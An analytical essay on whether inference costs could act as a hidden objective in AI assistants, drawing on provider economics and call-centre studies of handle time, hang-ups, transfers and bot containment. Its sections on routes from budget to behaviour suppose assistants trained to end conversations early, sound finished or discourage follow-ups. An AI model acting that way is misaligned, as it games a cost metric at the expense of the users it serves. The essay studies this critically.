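# Inference cost pressure as a hidden objective in the behaviour of AI assistants

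## How the cost of a reply could reach an assistant's behaviour

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer people by running a large language model, a program that composes text one fragment at a time. Running the model uses expensive chips and electricity. Engineers call this inference, to distinguish it from training, the earlier process that produces the model. The inference cost of a reply is the cost of computing it. A provider is the company that trains and serves a model, and an operator is a company that builds a product on a model and sets the model's instructions. A provider is also the operator of its own apps, as OpenAI is of ChatGPT.

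Whoever pays for the computing may want cheaper replies, and users may never know. This could affect how long an assistant's answers are, how soon it treats a matter as closed and how it responds to further questions. A goal that shapes an assistant's behaviour but is undisclosed to users is a hidden objective, whether or not anyone intended it. To judge whether reducing cost has become one, it helps to know what a reply costs, who pays for it and how a budget could change what a model writes.

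### What a reply costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. They compute a reply in two phases. During prefill, the model reads its entire input, and the chips can process the tokens in parallel because all of the text already exists. During decoding, the model writes the reply and must finish each token before starting the next. Prefill keeps the chips busy with arithmetic, while *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) describes decoding as limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory.

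Those numbers are the model's parameters, the billions of values that training has fixed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case, a model on a single chip with short texts. With N parameters of p bytes each, a bandwidth of B bytes per second, an arithmetic speed of C operations per second and b requests running together, each token takes up

max( pN / bB , 2N / C )

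seconds of chip time. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the parameters, which all b requests share. The right-hand term is the arithmetic, which every token needs for itself. A provider makes written tokens cheaper by batching more users' requests, until the two terms are equal and further batching saves nothing. Reading needs less help of this kind, because a single long prompt already supplies thousands of tokens to share one fetch.

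*The Cost of Context* (2026) measured energy use with vLLM, a common program for serving models. Writing a token took about 850 times as much energy as reading one when the text was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times as much at 112,000 tokens. The gap in list prices is far narrower. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Energy is only part of what a token costs, and list prices are partly a commercial decision, so neither ratio is the provider's own cost ratio. But operators pay the five-to-one ratio, and it is good enough for rough estimates.

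A conversation also becomes more expensive as it goes on. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software resends the whole exchange each time the user writes. If each turn adds 400 tokens, the model has to process 4,000 tokens of history before it can answer on the eleventh turn. Over all eleven turns, it processes 22,000 tokens of history, although the conversation is only 4,400 tokens long.

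Prompt caching removes most of this expense. The provider stores the processed form of the earlier text and reuses it. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal reading price for cached text on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the reading price for a cache that lasts five minutes and twice the reading price for one that lasts an hour. If a user returns after the cache has expired, the model has to read the text again at full price. In Anthropic's sample bill for an hour of coding with Opus 5.5, the model reads 50,000 tokens for $0.20 and writes 15,000 for $0.30. If 40,000 of the tokens it reads come from the cache, the reading cost falls to less than $0.05, while the writing still costs $0.30. When caching works, then, most of the cost comes from the length of the replies.

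### The size of the bill

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue, which it counts more generously than OpenAI does, and an operating loss of $567 million after a profit the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long ones, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

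These losses include research, training, salaries and marketing as well as the cost of answering users. OpenAI's cost of revenue is a closer measure of what it spends on answering users. It rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, and TechSpot names inference as the likely cause. Sacra, an investor-research firm, gives $8.4 billion for inference alone in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion for 2026. The two sets of figures are not fully consistent, but together they suggest that serving costs run to many billions of dollars a year and are rising. Sacra also reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but warns that this includes more than serving customers.

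Margins give a better sense of how much a saving would matter. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service, rose from 33 to 39 percent in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a margin of about 30 percent for the model GPT-5, compared with the 60 to 80 percent that software companies typically keep. OpenAI also tracks its "compute margin" internally, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, according to Fortune (2025), citing The Information.

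Falling unit costs may ease the pressure, but a provider's total spending on inference can still rise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. A provider spreads the cost of training over all its users but pays for inference with every use. Even as unit costs fell, OpenAI's serving bill grew because people used the service more and gave it harder work.

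### Who gains from a longer conversation

The motive to economise is clearest in a free tier. The user pays nothing and every token costs the provider money, so the provider gains from short replies and few turns, as long as users aren't so disappointed that they leave without ever subscribing. A flat subscription creates much the same motive, because the monthly fee is fixed and each further question reduces the profit from it. The most profitable subscribers therefore pay every month and ask little. OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users in the autumn of 2026, and consumers brought in about half of its revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from 凤凰网, a Chinese news site.

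Billing by the token reverses the provider's incentive, because a longer answer earns more as long as the price exceeds the cost of serving it. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from this kind of billing and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI also bills some ChatGPT Enterprise customers by the token. The operator who receives the bill wants shorter answers but has limited control over their length. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, point out that a firm controls the text it sends in, while the model determines how much text comes back. The operator also relies on the provider to count the tokens, so the provider could overcharge, a problem that *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses.

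There are limits to how much a provider can profit from padding, though. Business customers look at their bills, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) found corporate America in a phase of "AI sticker shock". Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A company that must buy expensive short-term capacity to meet demand may also earn little or nothing on the last tokens it sells.

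Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August expected them to bring in $1 billion a year. Each further turn in a conversation is another chance to show an ad, whereas a longer reply costs more without necessarily adding one. An assistant funded by advertising would therefore be most profitable if it gave short replies and kept the conversation going.

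Finally, a seller of customer-service software can charge a fixed fee for each case that its bot solves. The seller then earns nothing for tokens beyond those needed to solve the case, or for a cheap reply that fails. This brings the seller's interest closer to the customer's than the other arrangements do, as long as the count of solved cases is accurate. If a case counts as solved once the customer stops writing, the seller is also paid for premature closure, which means ending the work or the conversation before the user's problem is solved.

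Large providers run several of these arrangements at once, often with the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra both in its own apps and to outside operators who pay by the token. Habitually short replies would save the company money in the apps but reduce its revenue from the operators, so knowing that a company is short of money is not enough to tell whether the pressure is towards shorter or longer replies.

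### When a longer answer is the cheaper one

Even a provider that cares only about its computing bill has no simple reason to prefer short replies, because a longer reply can prevent a follow-up question. Suppose reading a token costs 1 unit and writing one costs 5. If a conversation holds 4,000 tokens and the reply to a follow-up would take 400, the follow-up costs 4,000 units for reading and 2,000 for writing, or 6,000 in all. Answering the likely question in advance adds 200 tokens to the present answer, at a cost of 1,000 units. The longer answer saves money on average if it lowers the chance of a follow-up by more than 1,000/6,000, or about 17 percentage points.

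Caching changes the result a good deal. With cached reading at a tenth of the price, the follow-up costs 400 + 2,000 = 2,400 units, and the extra 200 tokens must lower the chance of a follow-up by about 42 points. At a twentieth of the price the threshold is about 45 points, and at a fortieth about 48. In general, with a history of H tokens, a cached price of c per token, a follow-up reply of R tokens and an addition of A tokens, the addition pays when the chance falls by more than

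5A / (cH + 5R).

Cost pressure can favour long answers as well as short ones, depending on the length of the conversation and how much of it is cached. In a conversation of 40,000 tokens without caching, the threshold drops to about 2.4 points, and tuning an assistant to save money would favour adding every caveat and next step it could think of. In short, well-cached conversations, the same tuning would favour saying less and waiting for the user to ask.

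This calculation is rough. It uses list prices and leaves out the charge for writing to the cache, the user's new message, any hidden reasoning before the answer, and the cost of processing the 200 added tokens again if the conversation continues after all. It counts only one follow-up, though a muddled answer may lead to three. It also ignores revenue, although a provider that bills by the token would be paid for the follow-up.

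A more serious omission is why the user does not write again. A user who got what they needed and a user who gave up both save the provider the same 6,000 units. An assistant could also make a follow-up less likely without adding tokens, by sounding finished or by making further questions feel unwelcome. That is the best option on computing costs alone, so length by itself is a poor sign of a cost objective.

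### The routes from budget to behaviour

A budget affects an assistant's replies only if a person or procedure makes it do so, and it could do this most deeply through training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, providers train it further by reinforcement learning. Each reply the model produces receives a score, called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences between replies. A provider can subtract points for length, and the resulting habit is then part of the model wherever it is used. OpenAI openly aims for efficiency and tells business customers in its *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement that the model has been "trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries", but it doesn't describe the reward behind this.

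A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before the user's first message, is much easier to change. A line asking for brief answers takes effect at once, and the operator can remove it the same day. Users do not ordinarily see the prompt.

Default settings work more quietly still, above all reasoning effort, which governs how much a model thinks before and while it answers. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, worked out when such a default matters. In their model a provider sets a price p per token and a default number r of reasoning tokens, and the user keeps the default, changes it or leaves. The chance of a correct answer rises with r by ever smaller steps: Q(r) = D + A(1 − e^(−br)), where D is the accuracy without reasoning, A the most that reasoning can add and b the speed at which the gains run out. The provider's payoff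 is

(p − ρ)T(r) + αQ(r) − βt(r).

In this formula, ρ is the provider's cost per token, T(r) is the number of billed tokens, t(r) is the waiting time, and α and β are the weights the provider puts on accuracy and delay. If the margin p − ρ is large enough, the payoff grows with every additional token, and the provider prefers the longest default the user will accept. Setting p to zero approximates a flat subscription. More reasoning then adds to the provider's costs and benefits it only through better answers, so it prefers a shorter default. The user wants a longer one, because the only drawback of more reasoning is now the wait.

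Users can override the default, and Gundogan and colleagues prove that the default changes the outcome only if users put some value on not having to customise. If they do, the provider can move the default away from the amount of reasoning that suits them best by as much as that convenience is worth; otherwise, every user who stays ends up with their best amount. In their model, users know exactly how accuracy depends on reasoning. Hardly anyone who opens a chat app knows this, so defaults probably affect outcomes more in practice than in the model.

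The choice of model offers the largest savings, far more than shortening replies could. Anthropic charges $40 for a million output tokens from Fable 5.2 and $0.50 from Haiku 5.5 if the prompt is short, so Fable costs eighty times as much. An operator can save money by sending easy questions to a small model without instructing it to be brief. Users may notice only that the answers have become worse, or may notice nothing. Usage limits, such as a daily cap on messages, change what people bother to ask but not how the model writes. They are hard to hide because users run into them.

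The last route is through the metrics a company uses to choose between versions of its assistant. Suppose a provider tests two versions on users and compares their cost per conversation. The version that ends conversations sooner will tend to win, even though no one asked for an assistant that does this. A team trying to satisfy users, without considering cost, would pick the same version if it took the absence of a follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction.

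### What a claim of cost-driven behaviour must show

The same short answer can arise in three ways that deserve different judgements. In a disclosed trade-off, the company tells users that it has exchanged some quality or length for lower cost or higher speed, so they can decide whether to accept it. In an undisclosed trade-off, the company makes the same exchange without telling them. An unintended side effect comes from a choice made for another purpose, as with the team that misread silence as satisfaction. Only the undisclosed trade-off involves concealment, but a side effect can harm users just as much and can last longer, because no one is looking for it.

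Anyone who claims that cost has driven an assistant's behaviour has to show that a cost target existed, that it changed the behaviour, and that users were worse off as a result.

To show that an assistant has a cost target, evidence must show that the company's concern about cost was passed on to the assistant through a reward, a prompt or a default. OpenAI's compute margin shows only that the company minds its costs, as any company does. Evidence that a company profits from its assistant's behaviour is not enough either. Alavi and colleagues took 15,961 real prompts to ChatGPT, had a model rewrite each one to be polite or impolite with the meaning unchanged, and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo. The impolite versions drew replies about 14 tokens longer, on an average of nearly 500. The researchers estimate that the effect is worth up to $11 million a month in revenue for OpenAI, a ceiling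 based on comparing entirely impolite prompts with entirely polite ones. Nothing in the experiment suggests that OpenAI planned this, and reply length and revenue can rise together without a target.

Showing that a cost target changed an assistant's behaviour requires a comparison in which little else changed, such as the same model with and without a line in its system prompt. New releases seldom allow this because providers change the training, instructions and settings together. A company's account of what it did, or its leaked or published instructions, can serve as evidence instead. Users' impressions that a model has become lazy or curt are a reason to investigate, but a failed update could create the same impressions as a cost target.

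Loss to users is the element that people most often assume without checking. A model may use fewer tokens because it is better. Epoch AI reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to reach about 27 percent accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The provider saved computing with no loss of accuracy. A claim of harm needs evidence of something users would mind, such as more wrong answers, having to ask about the same problem again, or a larger bill for words that did not help them.

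## Call centres that judged agents on handle time

Companies tried to spend less on conversations long before they ran language models. In a call centre the main expense is agents' time, and researchers have studied in some detail how agents behave when managers measure it.

The usual measure is average handle time, the mean time an agent spends on a call, including hold time and work afterwards such as updating the customer's file. Ashkanani, Dunford and Mumford studied a US centre that handles patients' requests for healthcare services in *Impact of Motivation and Workload on Service Time Components* (2022). The centre's average was 289 seconds, of which agents spent 234 with the caller and 55 on work after the call.

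Managers need the mean handle time to decide how many agents to put on a shift. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) reports that staff often account for 70 percent or more of a call centre's operating costs. The load, L, is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the mean handle time in hours. If 120 people call every hour and each call takes five minutes, ten hours of work arrive every hour, and with fewer than ten agents the queue would grow without limit. Because calls arrive unevenly, managers add a margin, for example by employing L + c√L agents, where a larger c means shorter waits. With c set to 1, the centre needs 14 agents. If calls took four minutes, it would need 11.

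A manager needs only the centre's average handle time for planning. Judging each agent by their own average is a separate decision, and it gives the agent a reason to end calls sooner.

### Ten-second calls at a bank

The clearest record of agents ending calls too soon comes from a small call centre at an Israeli bank, where at most 13 regular agents worked at a time. Brown and colleagues obtained its data for all of 1999, when about 450,000 callers asked for an agent. The data included the history of each call, rather than the half-hourly averages that call centres more commonly kept.

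From January to October, 7 percent of calls lasted less than ten seconds. The centre's manager found that most of these calls were short because agents hung up on customers to get extra rest. The centre took steps against the practice in October, and the share fell to 2 percent in November and December. Mean service time rose from 185 to 200 seconds.

Agents had largely stopped hanging up on people, but the average handle time alone made service look 8 percent slower. If the very short calls lasted five seconds each, their decline accounts for about 10 of the 15 added seconds. The rest may reflect a different mix of calls late in the year.

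Brown and colleagues remark that agents quite commonly hang up on customers, often because of "distorted incentive schemes" that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled. They do not report that the bank had such a scheme. Its agents wanted rest, which they might have wanted under any system of pay, so the effect of a handle-time target cannot be isolated in this case. The case does show that ending calls prematurely can lower average handle time, and that this can go unnoticed in the average for months.

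### Time with the caller and time afterwards

A less drastic way to rest is to prolong the work after a call. Earlier studies that Ashkanani and colleagues cite found that agents use this time to recover, and supervisors find it hard to tell whether an agent is writing notes or taking a break. Managers generally want this time kept short, because extending it doesn't benefit the caller.

Ashkanani and colleagues studied how different agents at the healthcare call centre divide their time. They combined the logs of 113,389 calls that 82 agents handled in March and April 2017 with a survey in which 64 of the agents rated how much they worked for enjoyment and how much for money. The centre paid a fixed hourly wage, so the study does not test pay for speed.

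The researchers compared agents who scored high on enjoyment and low on money with agents who scored the opposite way. When few calls were coming in, those who enjoyed the work spent about 35 percent longer with callers and worked about 15 percent faster after the call. When the centre was busy, the difference in time with callers shrank to 5 percent, while the difference in speed after the call grew to 161 percent.

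In quiet periods, the agents who worked mainly for money had shorter total times and would have looked more efficient in a report of average handle time. Ashkanani and colleagues think this fits a common worry among managers, that agents with few calls to answer rush their callers to get more idle time. Two agents can also have the same average when one is patient with callers and the other hurries them and then rests. The researchers analysed times but not whether callers' problems were solved, so it is only an inference that the hurried callers got worse help.

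### Choosing which target to miss

Most call centres measure more than speed. *From performance management to managing performance* (Larsson, 2016) draws on interviews and observations of agents and managers in four work groups at the customer-support arm of the energy company Eon in Sweden, mostly between 2012 and 2014. The company set targets for call length and the time after calls, and also for customer satisfaction and sales.

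Agents who could not meet all their targets chose which ones to miss. Experienced agents mostly prioritised customer satisfaction, while newer ones prioritised speed at first and sales later. Very few prioritised solving problems. One agent said that ending a call by asking whether the customer needed help with anything else could raise the satisfaction score but made the call longer. Another tried to make customers happy but said that "the most important is to attain the targets". An agent with 14 years' service complained of having to pass cases on without learning whether the customer had received help.

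Agents also took short breaks during the time after calls, and some extended this time at the end of the day to avoid starting a call that might keep them late. Helping a colleague also slowed agents down, and they got no credit for it in their evaluations because the company did not measure helpfulness.

The money at stake was small. One manager estimated the difference in monthly pay between high and low performers at perhaps 20 kronor, and thought at least half of the group did not know their incentive targets. Another said bonuses arrived 15 months after the work that earned them. Agents who tried to work faster may have cared more about the follow-up meetings, where managers went through their figures with them, than about the pay. Larsson's evidence is qualitative and comes from a single company. It documents the trade-offs agents made, but cannot show how much customers lost as a result.

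### Passing the caller on

An agent can also shorten a call by transferring it. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a US bank whose managers examined transfers in late 2017. When callers wanted help with access to online banking, some agents transferred 3.8 percent of them and others transferred 36.9 percent.

In April 2018 the bank introduced a new scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts. One of the researchers explained the points in ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, an article on a trade site for call centres. Each call started at 80 points. The agent gained up to 20 for finishing in less than 85 percent of the average handle time for that type of call, and lost 20 for transferring it. With the full speed bonus, the possible scores were:

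| How the call ended | Under 85% of average handle time | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the problem | 100 | 80 |
| Agent transferred the caller | 80 | 60 |

A quick transfer could therefore earn as much as a slow solution. If an agent's first attempt failed and a second would take the call past the time limit, transferring at once earned up to 80 points. Trying again earned 80 if it worked and 60 if the agent still had to transfer the caller. The scoring favoured giving up early on hard problems. The managers intended this, because they wanted long cases to reach an expert quickly and short ones to stay with the agent who took the call.

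In the six months after the change, the median agent's transfer rate for these requests fell from 13.6 to 8.9 percent. The 15 percent of agents who transferred most showed no such fall. This is a before-and-after comparison, without a similar centre that kept its old scorecard, so other changes at the bank could have contributed. A lower transfer rate also doesn't prove that agents solved more problems, since some callers may have sat through a long, unsuccessful attempt instead.

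Hathaway and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants acted as agents. Some received a bonus for each request they solved, and others received the same bonus but paid a charge for each transfer. The charge reduced transfers by more than its effect on earnings could explain. People apparently overreact to a penalty, so a company that adds one to a scorecard may change behaviour more than it planned.

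The bank did pay agents for speed, but its scorecard also penalised transfers. None of these four studies ran a clean test, which would mean paying some agents for speed and not others, then counting how many problems each group solved.

### The cost of a solved problem

First-contact resolution is the share of problems solved without the customer having to come back. Combining it with handle time gives a better idea of what a call centre gets for its money. *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers* (Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues, 2012) combines the two in an "effective service rate". An agent who handles μ calls an hour, each with a chance p of solving the caller's problem, solves pμ problems an hour. The time per solved problem is the inverse, T/p, where T is the mean call length.

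In an invented example, agents spend 8 minutes on each call and solve 80 percent of problems, so each solved problem takes 8/0.80 = 10 minutes of agent time. A manager then pushes them to finish in 6 minutes, and they solve only 55 percent. Average handle time has fallen by a quarter, but each solved problem now takes 6/0.55, or about 10.9 minutes, which is 9 percent more. To break even, agents would have to solve 60 percent of problems in the shorter calls.

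Mehrotra and colleagues assume that callers have nowhere else to go and keep calling until their problem is solved. If each call has the same chance p of success, a customer makes 1/p calls on average. A hundred new problems an hour then produce 125 calls under the old policy and 182 under the new one. The workload rises from 1,000 minutes to 1,091, so the centre needs more agents even though its average handle time has fallen.

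Real callers sometimes give up. If only a share g of them try again after each failure, the average customer makes 1/(1 − g(1 − p)) calls. If half try again, the centre spends 8.9 minutes per customer under the eight-minute policy and eventually solves 89 percent of problems. Under the six-minute policy, it spends 7.7 minutes and solves 71 percent. Each solved problem still takes 10 minutes of agents' time under the eight-minute policy and 10.9 under the six-minute policy, but the company's total bill is lower with the shorter calls because more customers give up. In this example, the shorter calls cost the company more only if over 83 percent of unsuccessful callers try again.

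A company that looks only at its total bill may therefore find that poor service saves money, at least until customers leave. How often this happens depends on figures that the example assumes. Mehrotra and colleagues include repeat calls in their model but do not test whether pressure to be quick causes them.

### Why rewarding speed can cost care

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one example, a homeowner can easily check whether a building contractor finished on time, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are much harder to measure. Call centres can likewise measure an agent's speed much more easily than the care taken over a caller's problem.

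In their model, the agent divides effort between speed, s, and care, c. The burden of this effort on the agent depends only on the total, s + c. Up to a certain amount, agents are willing to work without any incentive. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured speed, at a rate a. A service provided with no care is worth nothing, however fast it is.

If a is zero, agents do the amount of work they are willing to do anyway. They do not mind how they divide it, so they follow the employer's request to be both quick and careful. Once a is positive, agents earn more by moving effort from care to speed, without adding to their work. They therefore put all their effort into speed, and the service becomes worthless. A negative bonus does not help either, because agents then make no effort to be quick and do less work overall. The employer does best with a fixed wage and no bonus, even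 if agents do not mind an uncertain income.

The result is this stark because the assumptions are. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat a more general case, in which effort on one task may make the other harder or easier. The best bonus for speed is then proportional to

B<sub>s</sub> − B<sub>c</sub> × (C<sub>sc</sub> / C<sub>cc</sub>).

B<sub>s</sub> is the value to the employer of a little more speed, and B<sub>c</sub> is the value of a little more care. C<sub>sc</sub> measures how much harder additional care becomes for the agent as effort on speed increases, and C<sub>cc</sub> measures how quickly additional care becomes harder as the agent takes more of it. When speed and care compete, C<sub>sc</sub> is positive and the bonus should be smaller. It may even be best to penalise speed. The bonus should be larger if effort on one makes the other easier, in which case C<sub>sc</sub> is negative.

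The effect on service therefore depends largely on how agents become faster. Leaving things out makes the service worse, but agents who learn the company's products and systems can be both quick and right. Larsson found that agents who had mastered the whole job could meet all their targets.

The bank's agents kept calls short by hanging up, which was cruder than neglecting one task for another because it involved no work at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case of a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

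### The case for measuring handle time

A long call can mean worse service for the callers still waiting. At the Israeli bank, about a fifth of the callers who asked for an agent gave up before they reached one, and shorter calls would have let agents answer more of them. Longer calls also don't help customers with simple problems, such as finding out whether a clinic offers a service. Agents can also spend less time on their notes after a call without harming the caller, as long as the notes are adequate.

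Defenders of the metric can also accept the multitask model and reply that call centres should measure quality as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor the quality of the work carefully. A call centre can do much the same by tracking repeat calls and customer satisfaction alongside handle time. Once it knows how often each agent solves the caller's problem, it can identify the agents who are fast because they are good at the job.

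This reply is sound if the measure of quality is sound, but first-contact resolution is harder to measure than time. Companies define it differently. A second call about the same problem is good evidence that the first one failed, but if there is no second call, the customer may just have given up. Research on whether first-contact resolution makes customers happier is mixed. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a survey in which it did and a study of banking and financial services that found no significant effect but acknowledged that its measure of satisfaction was weak.

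Call centres still need handle time to plan shifts, and it is reasonable as one measure among several. It is hard to defend as the main standard for judging individual agents, because agents can improve it by hanging up on callers, rushing them or transferring them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The arithmetic of repeat contacts is much the same for AI assistants, with tokens in place of minutes. An assistant in customer service may also face the same choice as the US bank's agents. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) lists AI chatbots among the channels in which a company must decide whether to keep helping a customer or transfer them to someone more skilled and often more expensive.

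The bank's agents hung up because they were tired or wanted a break. A model does not have this motive, because ending a conversation gives it no rest. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it has no personal cost of effort. If a model closes a matter too early, the cause must lie in its training, its instructions or the software around it. The fact that human agents cut calls short when left to themselves is therefore not evidence that a model will do the same.

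Training can still create the same pattern without the motive. Suppose the reward for a reply is M − kL, where M is the quality that the training process measures, L is the length in tokens and k is a length penalty. A useful 50-token warning that does not raise M lowers the reward by 50k, so training will tend to remove it. This pressure disappears if k is zero. A call-centre agent on a fixed wage, by contrast, may still hang up because they are tired.

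A fixed wage works in the multitask model because agents will do some unmeasured work if their employer simply asks. Earlier training or instructions may also make a language model careful about things its current reward does not measure. But further training with a length penalty can gradually weaken this habit, and the model has no professional pride or loyalty to customers to sustain it.

The habit would also be harder to spot in an AI assistant than it was in the call centres. The US bank's managers noticed something odd because agents handling the same requests had very different transfer rates. Copies of one model share the same training, so there may be no copy without the habit to compare the others with.

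The people who tune an assistant resemble call-centre agents more closely than the assistant does, because they have careers and targets. Their company's systems record computing costs automatically, but finding out whether users solved their problems takes much more work. If managers judge the team on cost per conversation, its members have a personal reason to prefer a version of the assistant that ends conversations early.

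## Phone lines and service bots judged by calls kept from staff

Keeping calls from reaching staff saves more of their time than hurrying them through calls. Automated phone menus have done this for decades, and chatbots built on language models now do it too. Deflection means steering people to a cheaper channel, such as a website or a bot, before they reach staff. The usual measure of success is containment, the share of contacts that end inside the automated system, whether or not it solved the problem.

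### Hang-ups that count as successes

The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) describes a phone line that the US Postal Service managed by the share of calls its automated system kept from agents. The system took more than 90 million calls in the 2020 fiscal year. The Postal Service aimed to keep 80 percent of calls from agents and reached 78 percent in the first eight months of the 2021 fiscal year, up from 62 percent in 2018. A package-tracking call cost about $5.91 in agent pay if it reached an agent and nothing extra if it stayed in the automated system. The inspectors estimated that keeping nearly 12 million tracking calls in the system saved close to $69 million in a year.

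The Postal Service counted as contained every call it did not transfer to staff, including those from people who hung up before getting what they wanted. In most contained calls, the caller hung up before the recorded thank-you message. Many of these callers may have been satisfied, since someone who has just heard where their package is has no reason to stay on the line. Others had given up, and the Postal Service could not tell the two groups apart. The inspectors concluded that the reported containment rate was too high and recommended counting abandoned calls separately, which management agreed to do.

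The system contained the highest share of calls, 93 percent, in the "general inquiries" category. But every call started in that category and stayed there unless the caller chose something more specific, so a caller who hung up during the opening menu was presumably counted as contained. In a survey of callers who had reached the end of the automated process, nearly four in ten said it had not resolved their issue. Even so, the share who were very or mostly satisfied rose from 44 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2020.

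An invented example shows how containment can rise without anyone getting more help. Of 100 callers, a bot helps 50 and transfers 30, and the other 20 hang up. Containment is 70 percent. The company then makes the transfer option harder to find, and half of the 30 give up. Containment rises to 85 percent, although the bot still helps only 50 people and staff now help 15 fewer. As with handle time, cost per solved problem would be a better measure, but the company would first have to find out which problems it had solved.

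### The Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration runs a national phone line for the about 74 million people who receive its benefits, many of them old or disabled. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agency's inspector general to examine its wait times. The resulting audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers October 2024 to September 2025.

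Automation handled an average of almost 2.9 million calls a month that year, up from about 300,000 the year before. In August 2024 the agency had moved to a new phone platform, which included a chatbot that answered 74 frequently asked questions. Callers could also use automated services for tasks such as checking a claim or ordering a replacement Medicare card. The 2.9 million figure covers all of these services, not just the chatbot.

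The agency said it served 68 million callers, 65 percent more than the year before. Automation accounts for the whole increase. The agency's figures imply an earlier total of about 41 million, of whom automation served fewer than 4 million and employees about 37 million. In the audited year, employees served 33 million. The auditors did not check the earlier year's data, so the comparison is approximate, but employees appear to have served fewer people than the year before.

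Social Security defined a served caller more strictly than the Postal Service defined a contained one. It excluded people who hung up on the automated system before giving a response or completing a task, 3.8 million of them between May and September 2025. A caller who hung up after hearing an answer to the wrong question would still seem to count as served. Until April 2025, the agency also counted each automated response as a call, so one person who asked about two things counted twice. The average of 2.9 million may therefore be too high. In September 2025, after the correction, automation handled 1.6 million calls, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* from AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That is still about five times the earlier monthly level.

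Callers who spoke to an employee could take a survey afterwards, and 87 percent of those who answered said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The agency did not offer this survey to callers who dealt only with automation, so the 87 percent does not measure how often automation solved a problem. Those callers made up just over half of the callers the agency counted as served. The agency collected comments about automated service through its website, where they were mixed with comments on everything else.

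About 25 million calls ended without any service. Some callers hung up while on hold, after average waits of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month. Others missed three callback attempts, or were still waiting for a callback when the agency cancelled all outstanding requests at the end of the day. The rest heard a message that the lines were full. Most of these people had been trying to reach an employee, so their calls are evidence of a staff shortage more than of an obstructive bot.

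### How an hour on hold became 16 minutes

The agency's main published figure was the "average speed of answer". Callers who faced a wait of more than five minutes could choose a callback and keep their place in the queue. Anyone who accepted the first callback offer was counted in the average as having waited zero minutes.

Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on the line, and these callers waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Another 23.8 million people received callbacks. Counting all of the callbacks as zero gives

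(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / (9.3 + 23.8) ≈ 17 minutes,

which is close to the published average of 15.9. The callbacks actually took 108.6 minutes on average. Putting that number in place of the zero gives about 95 minutes between asking for an employee and speaking to one.

More generally, if a share c of callers accept a callback immediately and the rest hold for h minutes, the published average is (1 − c)h. Here c was about 72 percent. If c rose to 80 percent and hold times stayed the same, the average would fall from about 17 minutes to 12. The agency could improve its main figure by persuading more people to accept callbacks, however long the callbacks took.

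It is arguably reasonable to treat callbacks differently, because a person waiting for one can do other things. The agency defined its measure as time spent actively waiting on hold, so by that definition it is correct to count a callback as zero. But Nextgov reports that the agency and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, used "average speed of answer" and "wait time" interchangeably, and most people would understand "wait time" as how long it takes to get help.

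### The agency's defence and its critics

The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the agency's phone data and found them accurate. They also concluded that service had improved over the year, and the measures that the agency had stopped publishing support this:

| Average, in minutes | October 2024 | Year's peak | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
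| Wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

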